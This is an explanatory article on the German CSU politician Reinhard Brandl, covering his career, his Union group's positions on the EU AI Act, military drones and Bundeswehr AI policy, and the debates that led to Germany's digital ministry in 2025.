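# Reinhard Brandl on the EU AI Act, defence technology and German digital policy

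## Reinhard Brandl's career and the offices he has held

Reinhard Brandl is a German politician of the Christian Social Union (CSU), a conservative party that stands for election only in Bavaria. He has represented Ingolstadt in the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, since 2009. The CSU sits there in a joint group, often called the Union, with its larger sister party, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), which stands in the rest of Germany. Brandl worked on defence and budgets in his earlier terms. He was then the group's digital policy spokesperson from 2021 to 2025, when the Union was in opposition and the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence. Since May 2025 he has been parliamentary secretary of the CSU members, a post that has more to do with running parliament than with any one subject.

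### Training and election

Brandl was born in Ingolstadt in 1977 and trained in industrial engineering, which in Germany combines engineering with business administration. According to his official Bundestag biography, for which members supply the details themselves, he studied at the University of Karlsruhe from 1997 to 2003, spent part of that time at the Institut National Polytechnique in Grenoble, and earned a degree from each. He was a doctoral candidate at the carmaker BMW in Munich from 2003 to 2006. The Technical University of Munich awarded him his doctorate in 2007 for work at the chair of internet-based business systems in its informatics department. He then sat on the management board of a firm in Eitensheim, near Ingolstadt, and worked as a consultant at Boston Consulting Group in 2009.

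Brandl came to digital policy with more technical training than the job requires, but his field was the business use of computer systems. He also earned his doctorate many years before the development of the large AI models that legislators argued over in 2023.

Brandl joined the CSU in 1997 and first stood in Ingolstadt in 2009. German voters cast a first vote for a constituency candidate and a second for a party list. Brandl has won the constituency on first votes five times.

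| Election | Brandl (first votes) | CSU in Ingolstadt (second votes) | Runner-up (first votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 57.2% | 49.6% | SPD, 15.4% |
| 2013 | 61.5% | 55.9% | SPD, 16.5% |
| 2017 | 49.5% | 41.7% | SPD, 13.6% |
| 2021 | 44.9% | 34.6% | SPD, 13.9% |
| 2025 | 47.1% | 40.3% | AfD, 20.1% |

Brandl's seat is safe for the CSU, which has won it at every election since 1953. Horst Seehofer, who became Bavaria's premier, held it from 1980 to 2008. Brandl has won a larger share of the vote than his party each time he has stood, by more than ten points in 2021, when the CSU did badly.

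Brandl's early specialisms were budgets and security. *Reinhard Brandl*, a 2017 speaker profile from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, lists him as a member of the Defence Committee and the Budget Committee, responsible for the budgets of the Interior Ministry and the German security authorities. In February 2024, after he had moved into digital policy, the Union nominated him to the Vertrauensgremium, a small confidential body that approves the intelligence services' secret spending plans. The nomination appears in the Bundestag paper *Wahl der Mitglieder des Vertrauensgremiums gemäß § 10a Absatz 2 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung* (2024).

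### Digital policy spokesperson in opposition

After the election of September 2021, the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) formed a government under Chancellor Olaf Scholz, which lasted from December 2021 to November 2024. Germans call this coalition the Ampel, or traffic light, after the parties' colours of red, green and yellow. The Union, which had led the government for sixteen years under Angela Merkel, went into opposition, and Brandl became its spokesperson on digital policy. Bitkom, the association of the German digital industry, introduced him by that title in a podcast series for the 2025 election. The episode covered company spin-offs and defence start-ups, so he was still dealing with defence, his earlier subject.

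A spokesperson leads the group's work on a subject and speaks for the group about it in the chamber and to the press. The post carries no state authority. An opposition spokesperson can help write motions, put questions to the government, press ministers and officials in committee, and try to get the answers into the newspapers.

A motion (Antrag) asks the Bundestag to adopt a position or to call on the government to act, and it does not become law even if it passes. Opposition motions seldom pass, because the governing parties hold the majority, but they oblige those parties to deal with a subject and take a public position on it. On 20 September 2022 the Union tabled the motion *Stillstand und unklare Zuständigkeiten in der Digitalpolitik beenden* ("End standstill and unclear responsibilities in digital policy", 2022). The committee's answer, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses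 für Digitales* (2023), is dated 3 July 2023, more than nine months later, which is about as long as the government delay criticised in the motion.

Questions are often the more useful tool. Any member can put written questions to the government, and a parliamentary group can submit a longer list, called a Kleine Anfrage (minor interpellation). The government has to reply, and its replies are public, so an opposition member can obtain dates, budgets and the names of responsible ministries that a minister might have preferred to leave vague. A quarter of a committee's members can also force a public expert hearing on a matter the Bundestag has referred to the committee. An opposition group as large as the Union could make good use of this rule.

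In opposition, the Union could introduce bills but could not pass them without votes from the governing Ampel coalition. Its members had even less influence over EU law. The European Commission drafts EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, negotiate the final text. The Ampel government therefore represented Germany in the negotiations on the AI Act. Germany's constitution allows the Bundestag to adopt an opinion that the government must take into account in EU negotiations, but this also requires a majority. Brandl could criticise the German position in Brussels and ask how it had come about, but he took no part in the negotiations.

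Spokespeople also coordinate between the federal and state levels, because the German states run much of the public administration. The CDU and CSU digital policy spokespeople from the Bundestag and the state parliaments met in Dresden on 23 and 24 September 2022 and agreed on a joint statement, the CDU/CSU's *Gemeinsame Erklärung der 2. Tagung der digitalpolitischen Sprecherinnen und Sprecher* (2022). It treats digitalisation as a task for every field of policy, from companies to public offices. Joint statements like this are poor evidence of any one participant's opinion.

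The same caution applies to motions. The September 2022 motion names the CDU/CSU group as its mover and ends with the names of Friedrich Merz, then chairman of the group, and Alexander Dobrindt, then leader of its CSU members, followed by "und Fraktion" ("and parliamentary group"). Brandl's name does not appear. The motion makes thirty demands, ranging from 5G coverage and electronic prescriptions to video games and farm software, and presumably several of the group's working groups supplied them. It is fair to treat such a motion as the line Brandl represented as spokesperson, but not as his own words or as a list of demands he would have picked himself. Speeches, committee questions, interviews and press statements under his name are better evidence of what he cares about, because he chooses the emphasis in them. Even so, a spokesperson speaks for colleagues and will not often stray from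 what they have agreed. The speeches are also short. One he gave on 5 December 2024 lasted three and a half minutes.

### Who else spoke for the Union on AI

Several of Brandl's colleagues also worked on AI, above all Ronja Kemmer, a CDU member from Ulm and an economist by training, who came to the subject more directly than he did. The curriculum vitae of Ronja Kemmer (2026) shows that from September 2018 to October 2020 she was the Union's lead member on the Bundestag's study commission on artificial intelligence, a body of members of parliament and outside experts. From December 2021 to February 2025 she was the group's lead member, or Obfrau, on the Committee on Digital Affairs. An Obfrau organises her group's work in a committee and settles the committee's agenda with her counterparts from the other parties.

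In practice, a spokesperson and an Obfrau divide their work loosely, and both comment publicly on the same laws. When a newspaper reports that "the Union" wants something on AI, it may well be quoting Kemmer. Her statements show where the group stood in those years. Brandl may have agreed with all of them, but that should be established from his own remarks.

### How the AI Act works

The law that occupied both of them, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and sets duties accordingly. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and certain forms of manipulation. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet strict requirements, including risk management, technical documentation, good-quality data and human oversight. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or serves as a safety component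 in a regulated product such as a medical device. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots, which must make clear that people are dealing with a machine, and to artificially generated images and recordings. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces hardly any new obligations. The category depends on the use, so the same technique can be almost unregulated in a video game and heavily regulated in a personnel department. Large models that serve many purposes fit this scheme badly because nobody can list their uses in advance. Legislators called them foundation models during the negotiations and "general-purpose AI models" in the final text, and gave their developers separate duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. The Act does not cover AI systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not apply to much of Brandl's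 defence work.

### Parliamentary secretary since May 2025

The Union won the February 2025 election and returned to government in coalition with the SPD. On 5 May 2025 the CSU members of the Bundestag elected Brandl as their parliamentary secretary. He succeeded Alexander Hoffmann, who had become their chairman.

A parliamentary secretary (Parlamentarischer Geschäftsführer) does work similar to that of a whip in the British Parliament. Parliamentary secretaries negotiate the agenda and speaking times with the other groups, decide much of their own side's internal business, and make sure enough members are in the chamber when a vote is close. They are not members of the government, unlike parliamentary state secretaries, who are ministers' deputies. Brandl is also not the First Parliamentary Secretary of the whole CDU/CSU group, which is a more senior post. Hülsmeier (2026), in *Dos Santos-Wintz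 übernimmt Schlüsselrolle in Unionsfraktion*, reported in August 2026 that the CDU member Catarina dos Santos-Wintz was to take that post, and described it as the second most important office in the group.

Brandl holds his post for the CSU-Landesgruppe, the organisation of CSU members within the joint CDU/CSU group. It has its own chairman and staff and tries to maintain a distinct profile. In a brochure from the years after the 2013 election, it called itself the voice of Bavaria in Berlin, while placing its work within the joint group. An officer of the Landesgruppe therefore has to balance loyalty to both groups, and part of his job is to settle differences between the sister parties before they reach the chamber.

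Brandl also belongs to the Council of Elders, which, according to the Bundestag's handbook, steers the work of parliament, decides on its internal affairs and drafts its budget. In June 2025 the Union nominated him as a full member of the Joint Committee, according to *Wahl der Mitglieder des Gemeinsamen Ausschusses gemäß Artikel 53a des Grundgesetzes* (2025). The committee is the emergency parliament that would act for both chambers if Germany were under attack and the Bundestag could not meet.

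Others took over digital policy. Ralph Brinkhaus, who had chaired the CDU/CSU group from 2018 to 2022, became its spokesperson on digital affairs and state modernisation and head of the corresponding working group, according to his curriculum vitae (2025). The group elected Franziska Hoppermann as deputy head of that working group on 3 June 2025, with 165 of 179 votes, according to *Ergebnisse der Wahlen vom 3. Juni 2025* (2025). Kemmer had become deputy chair of the whole group in April, with responsibility for research, technology and digital policy. Their counterpart in government is the new Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation under Karsten Wildberger.

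This changes how much weight Brandl's remarks carry. Until early 2025, his statements on digital policy were the official position of the largest opposition group. Since then he has had more influence over what the governing majority brings to the floor, but less authority to speak for it on AI, because Brinkhaus is the spokesperson.

### Posts outside the chamber

Brandl also chairs CSUnet, the CSU's working group on internet policy. According to the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung, the foundation close to the party, the group dates from September 2011 and Dorothee Bär was its first head. The chair gives Brandl a say in the party's digital programme independent of his role in the Bundestag.

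He also chairs the supervisory board of AININ, an AI network in Ingolstadt that brings together universities and other partners for research, so he has a stake in his region's research when he argues for research money or for rules that are easy on innovators. He has sat on the board of the Gesellschaft für Sicherheitspolitik, an association that promotes public debate on defence and security, since 2014, and has been its vice-president since 2019. In 2022 he became an alternate member of the advisory board of the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency, which has since become Germany's central supervisory authority for the AI Act. Kemmer joined the same board as a full member in November 2025.

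## Defence technology and AI for the Bundeswehr, 2009 to 2026

Brandl has been involved with defence longer than with his other subjects. After leaving school in 1996, he did his compulsory military service with the air force at Manching, just outside Ingolstadt. In parliament he sat on the committee that oversees the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. However, most of the Union's documented positions on drones and military AI come from his colleagues or from the parliamentary group as a whole.

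### Committee work before 2021

Brandl joined the Defence and Budget Committees, but the 2017 ICDS profile does not give the years. The Defence Committee examines the ministry's plans and the Bundeswehr's missions. The Budget Committee controls the money and often has more influence, because the ministry needs its approval for any purchase worth more than 25 million euros. Someone who sat on both could question a weapon when the Bundeswehr first requested it and again when the contract was ready to sign.

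In 2017, Brandl's budget brief was domestic security. The Bundeswehr has a separate chapter in the federal budget, Einzelplan 14, and separate rapporteurs, the members who review one ministry's figures for the committee. Five rapporteurs signed the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung des Haushaltsausschusses* (2025) on the 2026 defence budget. The Union's rapporteur was Andreas Mattfeldt of the CDU, and Brandl was not among the five. Brandl's committee work is good evidence that he knows how the state pays for security, but much weaker evidence that he shaped what the Bundeswehr buys.

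In late 2013, Brandl spoke in the Bundestag debate on Germany's contribution to UNMISS, the United Nations mission in South Sudan. The Bundeswehr needs parliament's consent for armed missions abroad. According to the Bundestag record, Brandl was the last speaker before the roll-call vote.

Brandl did not speak for the Union in two early Bundestag debates on drones. On 5 June 2013 the Union and the FDP, then governing together, called a debate on the Bundeswehr's use of drone technology, weeks after the defence ministry had abandoned Euro Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone. The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 17/242* (2013) lists five Union speakers, but not Brandl. He is also absent from the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 18/45* (2014), which covers a debate on drone purchases that the Left Party called on 2 July 2014. Florian Hahn spoke both times and was the only CSU member to do so, so the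 party had probably left the subject to him. Each group has only a few minutes to share among its speakers in such debates, so Brandl's absence does not show what he thought about drones.

### The dispute over armed drones

For much of the 2010s, German politicians argued about whether the Bundeswehr's drones should carry missiles. These drones were large aircraft that a crew flies by remote control, and a soldier would have decided when to fire, so the dispute was about the use of force at a distance and had little to do with AI.

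The Greens opposed arming the Bundeswehr's drones. Katja Keul (2019), a Green member, told the Bundestag on 20 December 2019 that armed drones had made the world less safe. She also said the government had a duty to ensure that the law was followed at Ramstein, the American air base in Germany that plays a part in US drone operations. She argued that buying armed drones itself would hardly make the government more credible. Her group voted against an FDP motion in favour of arming the drones.

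The Union wanted the missiles, mainly to protect German troops. The Budget Committee approved 140 of them on 6 April 2022, when the Union was in opposition and the Greens were in government. In *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig*, Thorsten Frei (2022), then First Parliamentary Secretary of the Union's parliamentary group, welcomed the decision on the group's behalf. He expected armed drones to improve soldiers' protection considerably in many cases. He also attacked the SPD, which had blocked the step while governing with the Union, and said its change of position was not credible. He complained that the coalition had tied its approval to a declaration of mistrust in the Bundeswehr.

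Keul and Frei were largely answering different questions. An armed drone may well save a patrol under attack, and a state that owns armed drones may still find it harder to object to how an ally uses them. Brandl belonged to the group that took Frei's side, but Frei chose the wording and emphasis of the argument.

### Cyber defence, drones and start-ups in opposition

Brandl's work as digital policy spokesperson came closest to defence in computer security. The group's September 2022 motion on digital policy linked Germany's military and civil cyber capabilities.

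The war in Ukraine then shifted the Union's attention from the few expensive drones its members had been arguing about to small, cheap ones that an army uses up in large numbers. In its draft motion *Aufbau einer Drohnenarmee* (2024) ("Building a drone army"), the group called for a separate branch of the Bundeswehr to use drones and defend against them.

In the text it put to the Bundestag, the group wrote that drones could be paired with AI image databases to recognise what their cameras see. It described this pairing as still limited, but warned that large technical leaps could come at any time. It also argued that better drones would be harder to stop and that defence against them would no longer work without AI. The point about defence is the stronger one, because it holds even for a country that never wants autonomous weapons of its own. To support its case, the group quoted Chancellor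 Scholz's speech of 27 February 2022, three days after Russia's full-scale invasion, in which he asked what capabilities Putin's Russia possessed and what Germany needed in reply. Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, reported that the motion failed.

The group returned to the subject on 13 January 2025, six weeks before the election, in the Bundestag paper *Rolle neuer Aufklärungs- und Wirkmöglichkeiten in der Bundeswehr* (2025), a list of questions to the government about new means of reconnaissance and attack. The group said armies were increasingly using civilian technology and "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military buyers, and gave Ukraine's systematic use of small drones as the example. In a separate list of questions about AI, data software and drones, also in the Bundestag papers, Bundestag members thought the government had drawn too few conclusions from the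 war for its own purchasing.

If useful military technology now comes from the civilian market, young companies matter more to the Bundeswehr than they did when it bought mainly from a few large arms manufacturers. This topic suits Brandl's background in business computing, and he discussed it in his podcast with Bitkom.

### How the AI Act treats military systems

Whether the AI Act applies to a defence start-up's product depends largely on the word "exclusively" in Article 2's military exemption. Targeting software made only for the Bundeswehr is exempt, but a company that also sells its image recognition to civilian customers has to check the civilian product against the Act. The Bundeswehr is in a similar position. Its software for recruiting, promoting and paying people is not military merely because soldiers use it.

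The defence ministry (BMVg) sets out how it handles the exemption in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an AI concept numbered K-9000/102 that has been in force since 9 April 2026. Project teams must decide whether a system's purpose brings it under the exemption and record the decision. They must decide as early as possible, normally while they are still analysing what the Bundeswehr needs. The ministry says it wants the exemption because duties to disclose information can conflict with military secrecy and duties to document systems can slow the build-up of new capabilities. It tells staff always to examine how far the exemption can apply, so in doubtful cases they have an incentive to find that it does.

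Exempt systems remain subject to data protection rules and international humanitarian law. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, requires states to examine whether a new weapon would break international law, and the ministry applies it to weapons that contain AI. The ministry also follows NATO's principles for responsible military AI, which include accountability, traceability and reliability. The main difference from the civilian rules is that the ministry organises the legal review of the weapons it wants.

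K-9000/102 mostly lists work still to be done. The ministry wants AI to speed up decisions on the battlefield, make up for staff shortages and take over routine office work. It plans basic AI training for everyone with access to Bundeswehr computer systems, and further courses for regular users and for managers. It wants to avoid closed proprietary software where possible, so that it can inspect the algorithms and keep control of its data. Staff in critical posts are to keep practising without AI in case an enemy disrupts it. Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues (2026) were blunter than the ministry about the Bundeswehr's current state in *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, written in March 2026 for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the foundation close to the CDU. They found considerable gaps in the Bundeswehr's capabilities on the digital battlefield and called for closer work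 with business, different planning and procurement, and a change of attitude in both the forces and the ministry.

### Human control over weapons

Germany made a political commitment in the Paris Declaration of February 2025 to keep human judgement and control over military force at a level that suits the context. The BMVg interprets this with some freedom, distinguishing human control from human interaction, meaning a person's involvement in choosing and attacking a target. It holds that people should take part whenever possible, but that not every use of a weapon requires this. Less involvement may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

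Elsewhere in the same concept, the ministry describes AI as a tool that supports decisions but does not make them. The two positions are consistent only if "control" includes what people decide in advance, such as the area in which a weapon may operate and the kinds of target it may attack. That reading is defensible, because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to approve each shot, but it shifts much of the responsibility from the person who fires to the people who designed and authorised the system.

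The ministry also defines lethal autonomous weapons narrowly. Such a weapon must be intended primarily to use deadly force solely against people. It must also perceive its surroundings, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without human influence or control. A drone that finds and destroys tanks on its own falls outside this definition because its targets are vehicles. So does a drone that hunts people but does not learn from the results. Germany takes part in international efforts to regulate or outlaw lethal autonomous weapons, and under this definition it can do so while buying weapons with a good deal of autonomy.

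These distinctions come from the ministry, not Brandl. While he was in opposition, the Union's motions and questions dealt more with what the Bundeswehr lacked than with who should decide to fire.

### Drones since the return to government

In February 2026 the Bundestag conditionally approved drones for the Bundeswehr that fly into their target and detonate a warhead, the government-backed website deutschland.de reported in *Kamikaze drones for the German Armed Forces* (2026).

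On 27 July 2026, the CSU's members in the Bundestag went much further, using a draft resolution to call for a German fleet of at least 100,000 drones of every size, according to n-tv's *CSU fordert Drohnenflotte mit mindestens 100.000 Flugfahrzeugen für Deutschland* (2026). As the group's parliamentary secretary, Brandl is more closely associated with this demand than he was with the 2024 drone motion, although the draft resolution is also a collective text.

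The figure covers everything from small quadcopters to large aircraft, so without a breakdown it gives little idea of cost or military value. Having 100,000 drones would also make the ministry's rules harder to follow. The Bundeswehr could hardly train a pilot for each one, and the more drones one soldier has to supervise, the more often the software will choose the target.

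## The Scholz government's AI strategy and the call for a digital ministry, 2021 to 2025

As digital policy spokesperson, Brandl spent three years criticising how the Ampel coalition organised digital policy. His parliamentary group first complained that nobody could tell which minister was in charge, and from 2023 also that the government had no new ideas on AI. The coalition parties voted down the group's two motions on these subjects, but Germany still established a digital ministry in 2025.

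### Who was in charge

On 8 December 2021, the day he took office, Scholz issued a decree that turned the transport ministry into the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV), under Volker Wissing of the FDP. The BMDV took over telecommunications and general digital policy from the economics ministry and gave it responsibility for video games. The interior ministry took over control of the federal administration's IT from the Chancellery.

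The Union sent the government 62 questions about these changes, including how many fax machines were still in federal offices. The federal government replied on 21 March 2022 (Bundesregierung, 2022). It gave a single answer to nineteen of the questions, including why it had not put all digital powers in one ministry and which ministry coordinated the rest. It wrote that digitalisation affected every ministry and that the BMDV would lead work on a new digital strategy. It gave no count of the fax machines, but conceded that nobody coordinated the replacement of old IT across ministries.

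| Subject | Who led it in March 2022 |
|---|---|
| Digital strategy | BMDV |
| National AI strategy | Research, economics and labour ministries |
| German position on the AI Act | Economics and justice ministries |
| Digital identities | Interior ministry overall; economics ministry and BMDV for parts |
| Data policy | Undecided |
| Central digital budget | Undecided |

The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport therefore led neither the AI strategy nor the German position on the AI Act. Because three ministries led the strategy, no single minister had to answer for it if it failed. Some division of responsibility is unavoidable, since any digital minister would have to negotiate with colleagues about hospitals or labour law.

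### The motion of September 2022

The cabinet adopted its digital strategy on 31 August 2022. The Bundesregierung's *Digitalstrategie* (2022) noted that Germany ranked 13th of 27 in the EU's index of digital economies and societies, and 18th for digital public services, and set a goal of reaching the top ten. Each ministry was to carry out its own projects. The coalition had also promised a digital budget with extra money for the most important shared projects, but three ministries and the Chancellery were still working on a concept for it.

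The Union tabled its motion three weeks later. In it, the group complained that three ministries shared the lead on the data strategy, and that four ministries and the Chancellery shared the lead on digital identities, which let people prove who they are online. The complaint about digital identities was a little harsh, because the government had told the group in March that the interior ministry was responsible for the whole project. The group also objected to a committee of state secretaries under the head of the Chancellery, which in its view had taken decisions on flagship projects away from the BMDV. It blamed the same confusion over responsibilities for Germany's weak voice in the AI Act negotiations.

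The group asked for a "real" digital ministry that would lead specific projects and steer digital policy across the government. It also wanted the digital budget to run over several years, starting with the 2023 federal budget. The two demands depend on each other. A ministry without its own money can coordinate only willing colleagues, and large software projects take longer than the single year a federal budget covers.

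The Bundestag debated the strategy and the motion together on 22 September 2022. Wissing opened by blaming the previous government, telling members that what the Ampel had inherited was nothing to be proud of (*Rede zur Digitalstrategie der Bundesregierung*, 2022). The Bundestag record lists Nadine Schön of the CDU as the Union's first speaker and Brandl as a later one.

Brandl also heckled Carolin Wagner of the SPD as she defended the government's plans for sharing transport data. When she challenged the Union to keep claiming that the plans were not a strategy, he called out "Der Strategie von Andi Scheuer!" ("Andi Scheuer's strategy!"), according to the Bundestag minutes. Andreas Scheuer, a CSU colleague, had preceded Wissing as transport minister, so Brandl was apparently claiming the plans for his own party. It was a decent debating point, but it fits badly with a motion that accused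 the Ampel of bringing digital policy to a standstill.

The easiest way to answer the Union's criticism was to point to its own years in office. Tabea Rößner of the Greens said in the same debate that earlier governments had raised their broadband target from 2 megabits per second in 2009 to 50, then 100, then a gigabit, and had missed every one of these targets. She blamed their support for vectoring, a technique that speeds up old copper lines, for holding back fibre. The charge was particularly awkward for the CSU, whose ministers had run the transport ministry from 2009 to 2021. One of them, Alexander Dobrindt, had been the first minister with "digital infrastructure" in his title, and he signed the 2022 motion.

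Germany's place in the EU index did not help the Union either. In an April 2022 paper, the industry association Bitkom (2022) reported that Germany ranked 11th. The fall to 13th came in an edition based largely on data from 2021, when the Union governed for all but the last few weeks. Bitkom partly agreed with the opposition on the strategy itself. On the day of the debate, it called the strategy an important milestone but found that many areas lacked clear targets and timetables.

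### The answer from the digital committee

The committee voted on the motion on 21 June 2023. The three governing parties and the AfD rejected it, the Left Party abstained, and only the Union voted in favour. The Union's rapporteur was Marc Biadacz of the CDU, not Brandl.

According to the Bundestag committee's report, the SPD asked why the Union had waited so long to put its motion on the agenda if the matter was urgent. The SPD also thought that founding a ministry in a tight budget year contradicted the Union's usual calls for thrift. In the motion, the Union had asked for 15 billion euros for gigabit networks by 2025, and the SPD replied that the government had provided 17 billion. The FDP called the motion a jumble of demands and said the Union had left the Ampel coalition a very poor starting point.

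The Greens and the Left Party pointed to the Online Access Act of 2017, which required German authorities to offer their services online by the end of 2022. A Union-led government had passed it without binding technical standards, and both parties blamed this for the slow progress since. The criticism is hard to dismiss, because the Union's own motion mentioned 540 services that authorities still had to put online.

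The committee's report, however, contains no reply from any of the three governing parties on the digital budget. The Union repeated that the government had still not presented one, and the Left Party agreed. The AfD supported both a digital budget and a digital ministry, yet voted against the motion.

Shortly before the government's digital summit in Jena in November 2023, the group tried again, saying that the Ampel's digital policy had had hardly any effect and demanding a fresh start, Das Parlament reported. According to a Bundestag paper from that autumn, the advisory board that the government had set up to monitor its digital strategy had also publicly criticised unclear responsibilities and a lack of leadership from the BMDV.

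### AI as a "key technology"

Germany's AI strategy dated from 2018, when Angela Merkel was chancellor. On 4 July 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the CDU/CSU group adopted a position paper on what should follow that strategy, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft*. Thorsten Frei and Stefan Müller published the paper for the group, and it does not name Brandl.

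The group praised the Ampel for continuing measures the Union had started, such as a programme for 100 AI professorships, but found no new ideas beyond them. It worried most about foundation models. It wrote that many experts thought Europe had only one that could compete with American models, and that Germany risked depending heavily on American technology.

Its main remedy was more computing power. Training a large model takes thousands of graphics processors, and Germany's largest stock for research, at Jülich, had 3,744. The group thought new data centres would take too long, so it wanted to expand the public supercomputers at Jülich, Stuttgart and Garching. Start-ups would get their own share of the machines, without having to file complicated applications or compete with climate researchers and other users.

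The group also wanted the state to act as an "anchor customer". Public bodies would hold competitions and order AI products still in development, as the German Aerospace Center had done with small rockets and quantum computers in a 600-million-euro programme. Young companies would gain income and a well-known first client, and the state would bear the risk that a product never worked. The group wanted SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, to design the scheme. Its other demands covered open-source AI, university spin-offs, quantum computing, recruitment from abroad and AI systems that federal offices could run on their own servers to keep confidential material from leaking to outside providers.

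The group expected neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of the brain, to become the decisive "gamechanger" in AI, but the leading models of 2026 still run on graphics processors and similar hardware.

The paper became a motion, which the Bundestag first debated on 28 September 2023. The motion had nine demands because the group had split the one on computing power in two. The group also added that the government planned to cut AI funding by almost a quarter. The motion did not estimate the cost of its proposals, which the government was to pay for out of existing funds.

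### The hearing and the disputed sums

The motion went to the research committee, where Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU handled it for the Union. After it had been there for half a year, the Union used a rule that lets a parliamentary group demand a progress report on delayed business. On 24 April 2024, the committee agreed to a public hearing.

Seven experts, most of them professors, attended the hearing on 15 May. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024), the Union thought the hearing had confirmed its proposals, especially the need for more computing capacity. The SPD had heard that supercomputers were not enough and that Germany also needed smaller centres of expertise.

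The parties also disagreed about money:

| Party | Figure | What it was meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Planned cut of almost 25% | The Ampel was neglecting AI |
| SPD | 85 million euros in 2020, over 400 million in 2023 | The Ampel had more than quadrupled investment |
| Greens | 5 billion euros earmarked for the old AI strategy, only half of it used | The Union had failed to deliver when it governed |
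| Greens | 1.75 billion euros from two public investment funds | The Ampel was backing new technology |

The first two figures do not contradict each other, since a government can raise spending for several years and then plan a cut. The SPD's comparison is also less flattering to the party than it looks, because the SPD was in government in 2020 too. The Greens' figure of 5 billion was more damaging to the Union, because it suggests that the earlier government had announced large sums for AI without being able to spend them. The Union was now making a similar criticism of the Ampel.

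The coalition also argued that the motion contained little new. The Greens pointed to the AI action plan that the FDP-led research ministry had published in November 2023. The FDP, whose rapporteur was Maximilian Funke-Kaiser, cited an OECD report that found Germany already well placed. The Union read the same report as praise for the 2018 strategy, which it wanted to develop further. The action plan came out several weeks after the Union's motion, but it had largely made the motion redundant by the time the committee voted.

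Some of the criticism concerned gaps in the motion. The Greens said it lacked a European perspective. BSW, a small party that had split from the Left, said it didn't mention jobs or military AI. The omission of military AI was odd, since the Union called for a drone army in the same year. The SPD asked how the Union intended to pay for its proposals. On 12 June 2024 the committee recommended rejecting the motion. Only the Union supported it, and the AfD abstained.

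### How much of its strategy the Ampel carried out

Bitkom counted 28% of the digital strategy's projects as complete at the end of 2024 (*Für ein echtes Digitalministerium*, 2024). It had considered the programme ambitious but realistic, so unrealistic promises alone do not explain the low figure.

Wissing had defended the record in May 2024 in the FDP's *Deutschland holt bei Digitalisierung auf* (2024), pointing to 5G coverage and the millions of people using electronic prescriptions. He concluded that Germany had become noticeably more digital in two years. He may well have been right. Counting finished projects gives a minor website the same weight as a national prescription system, and the strategy had another year to run.

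Bitkom's figure still supports the Union's complaint that the Ampel announced more than it delivered, but it is weaker evidence for the Union's explanation. Slow procurement, the federal system and the coalition's quarrels over money could all have delayed the same projects. Bitkom also wanted a digital ministry, so it had an interest in blaming the way the government had divided the work.

### Brandl in the coalition talks

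After the February 2025 election, the Union and the SPD set up a working group on digital policy. *Der Weg nach der BTW 2025* (2025), a list of the negotiators by the consultancy 365 Sherpas, puts Brandl first among the three CSU members. Manuel Hagel led for the CDU and Armand Zorn for the SPD. Ronja Kemmer was also in the group.

Brandl therefore took part in the negotiations, but he probably did not write the passage on the ministry. The negotiators' draft of 19 March (AG 3 Digitales, 2025) lists names beside each block of text. Zorn and Kristina Sinemus, the CDU digital minister of Hesse, are listed beside the passage on the ministry, and Brandl's name appears nowhere in the draft. The proposal went further than the 2022 motion. The new ministry was to manage a digital budget and approve every item of federal IT spending.

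heise online's *Coalition negotiations* reported that the working group's supposedly final paper called for central, strategic use of the federal IT budget but no longer mentioned a digital ministry. It added that working groups did not decide on ministries anyway. The party leaders made that decision, and they included a digital ministry in the coalition agreement of 9 April. Brandl had represented the demand in opposition and took part in the talks, but the documents don't support crediting him with much more than that.

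The agreement also included the anchor customer idea from the 2023 position paper, but applied it to the digital economy in general. Jörg Bienert, one of the experts at the 2024 hearing, welcomed this and the plans for AI infrastructure on behalf of the German AI industry's association, the KI Bundesverband (2025), and urged the parties to act quickly.

### The new ministry and its critics

Nine days after agreeing to create a digital ministry, the parties were still negotiating its powers, dpa-AFX (2025) reported, and Bitkom's president warned them against creating a digital ministry in name only. The CDU received the ministry and gave it to Karsten Wildberger, who had run the electronics retailer Ceconomy.

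Chancellor Merz created the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS) by decree on 6 May 2025. According to the Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, the ministry is responsible for the digital state, the digital economy, digital infrastructure and international digital policy, among other things, and took over these tasks from several ministries and the Chancellery. It must also approve other ministries' major IT spending. AI research, however, belongs to the research ministry under Dorothee Bär of the CSU, so responsibility for AI policy is still split between ministries.

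The Union thus got the "real" ministry it had asked for in 2022, without transport attached, but made much less progress on funding. A Bundestag paper from mid-2026 puts the BMDS's share of federal digital spending at about 11%, with most of the rest in other ministries and special funds. Wildberger's right of approval lets him stop projects but not fund them. *BMDS Budget Insufficient for Digital Breakthrough* (2025), from the internet industry association eco, calls a core budget of 1.36 billion euros for 2026 far too small.

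The same Bundestag paper cites Bitkom's count that only about 9% of the new government's digital projects were complete after a year. That is no worse than one would expect so early in a four-year term, and Bitkom's own headline was that the ministry had achieved much and still had much to do. Wildberger told the Bundestag in *Rede zum Haushaltsgesetz 2027* (2026) that he wanted a more capable state rather than a bigger one.

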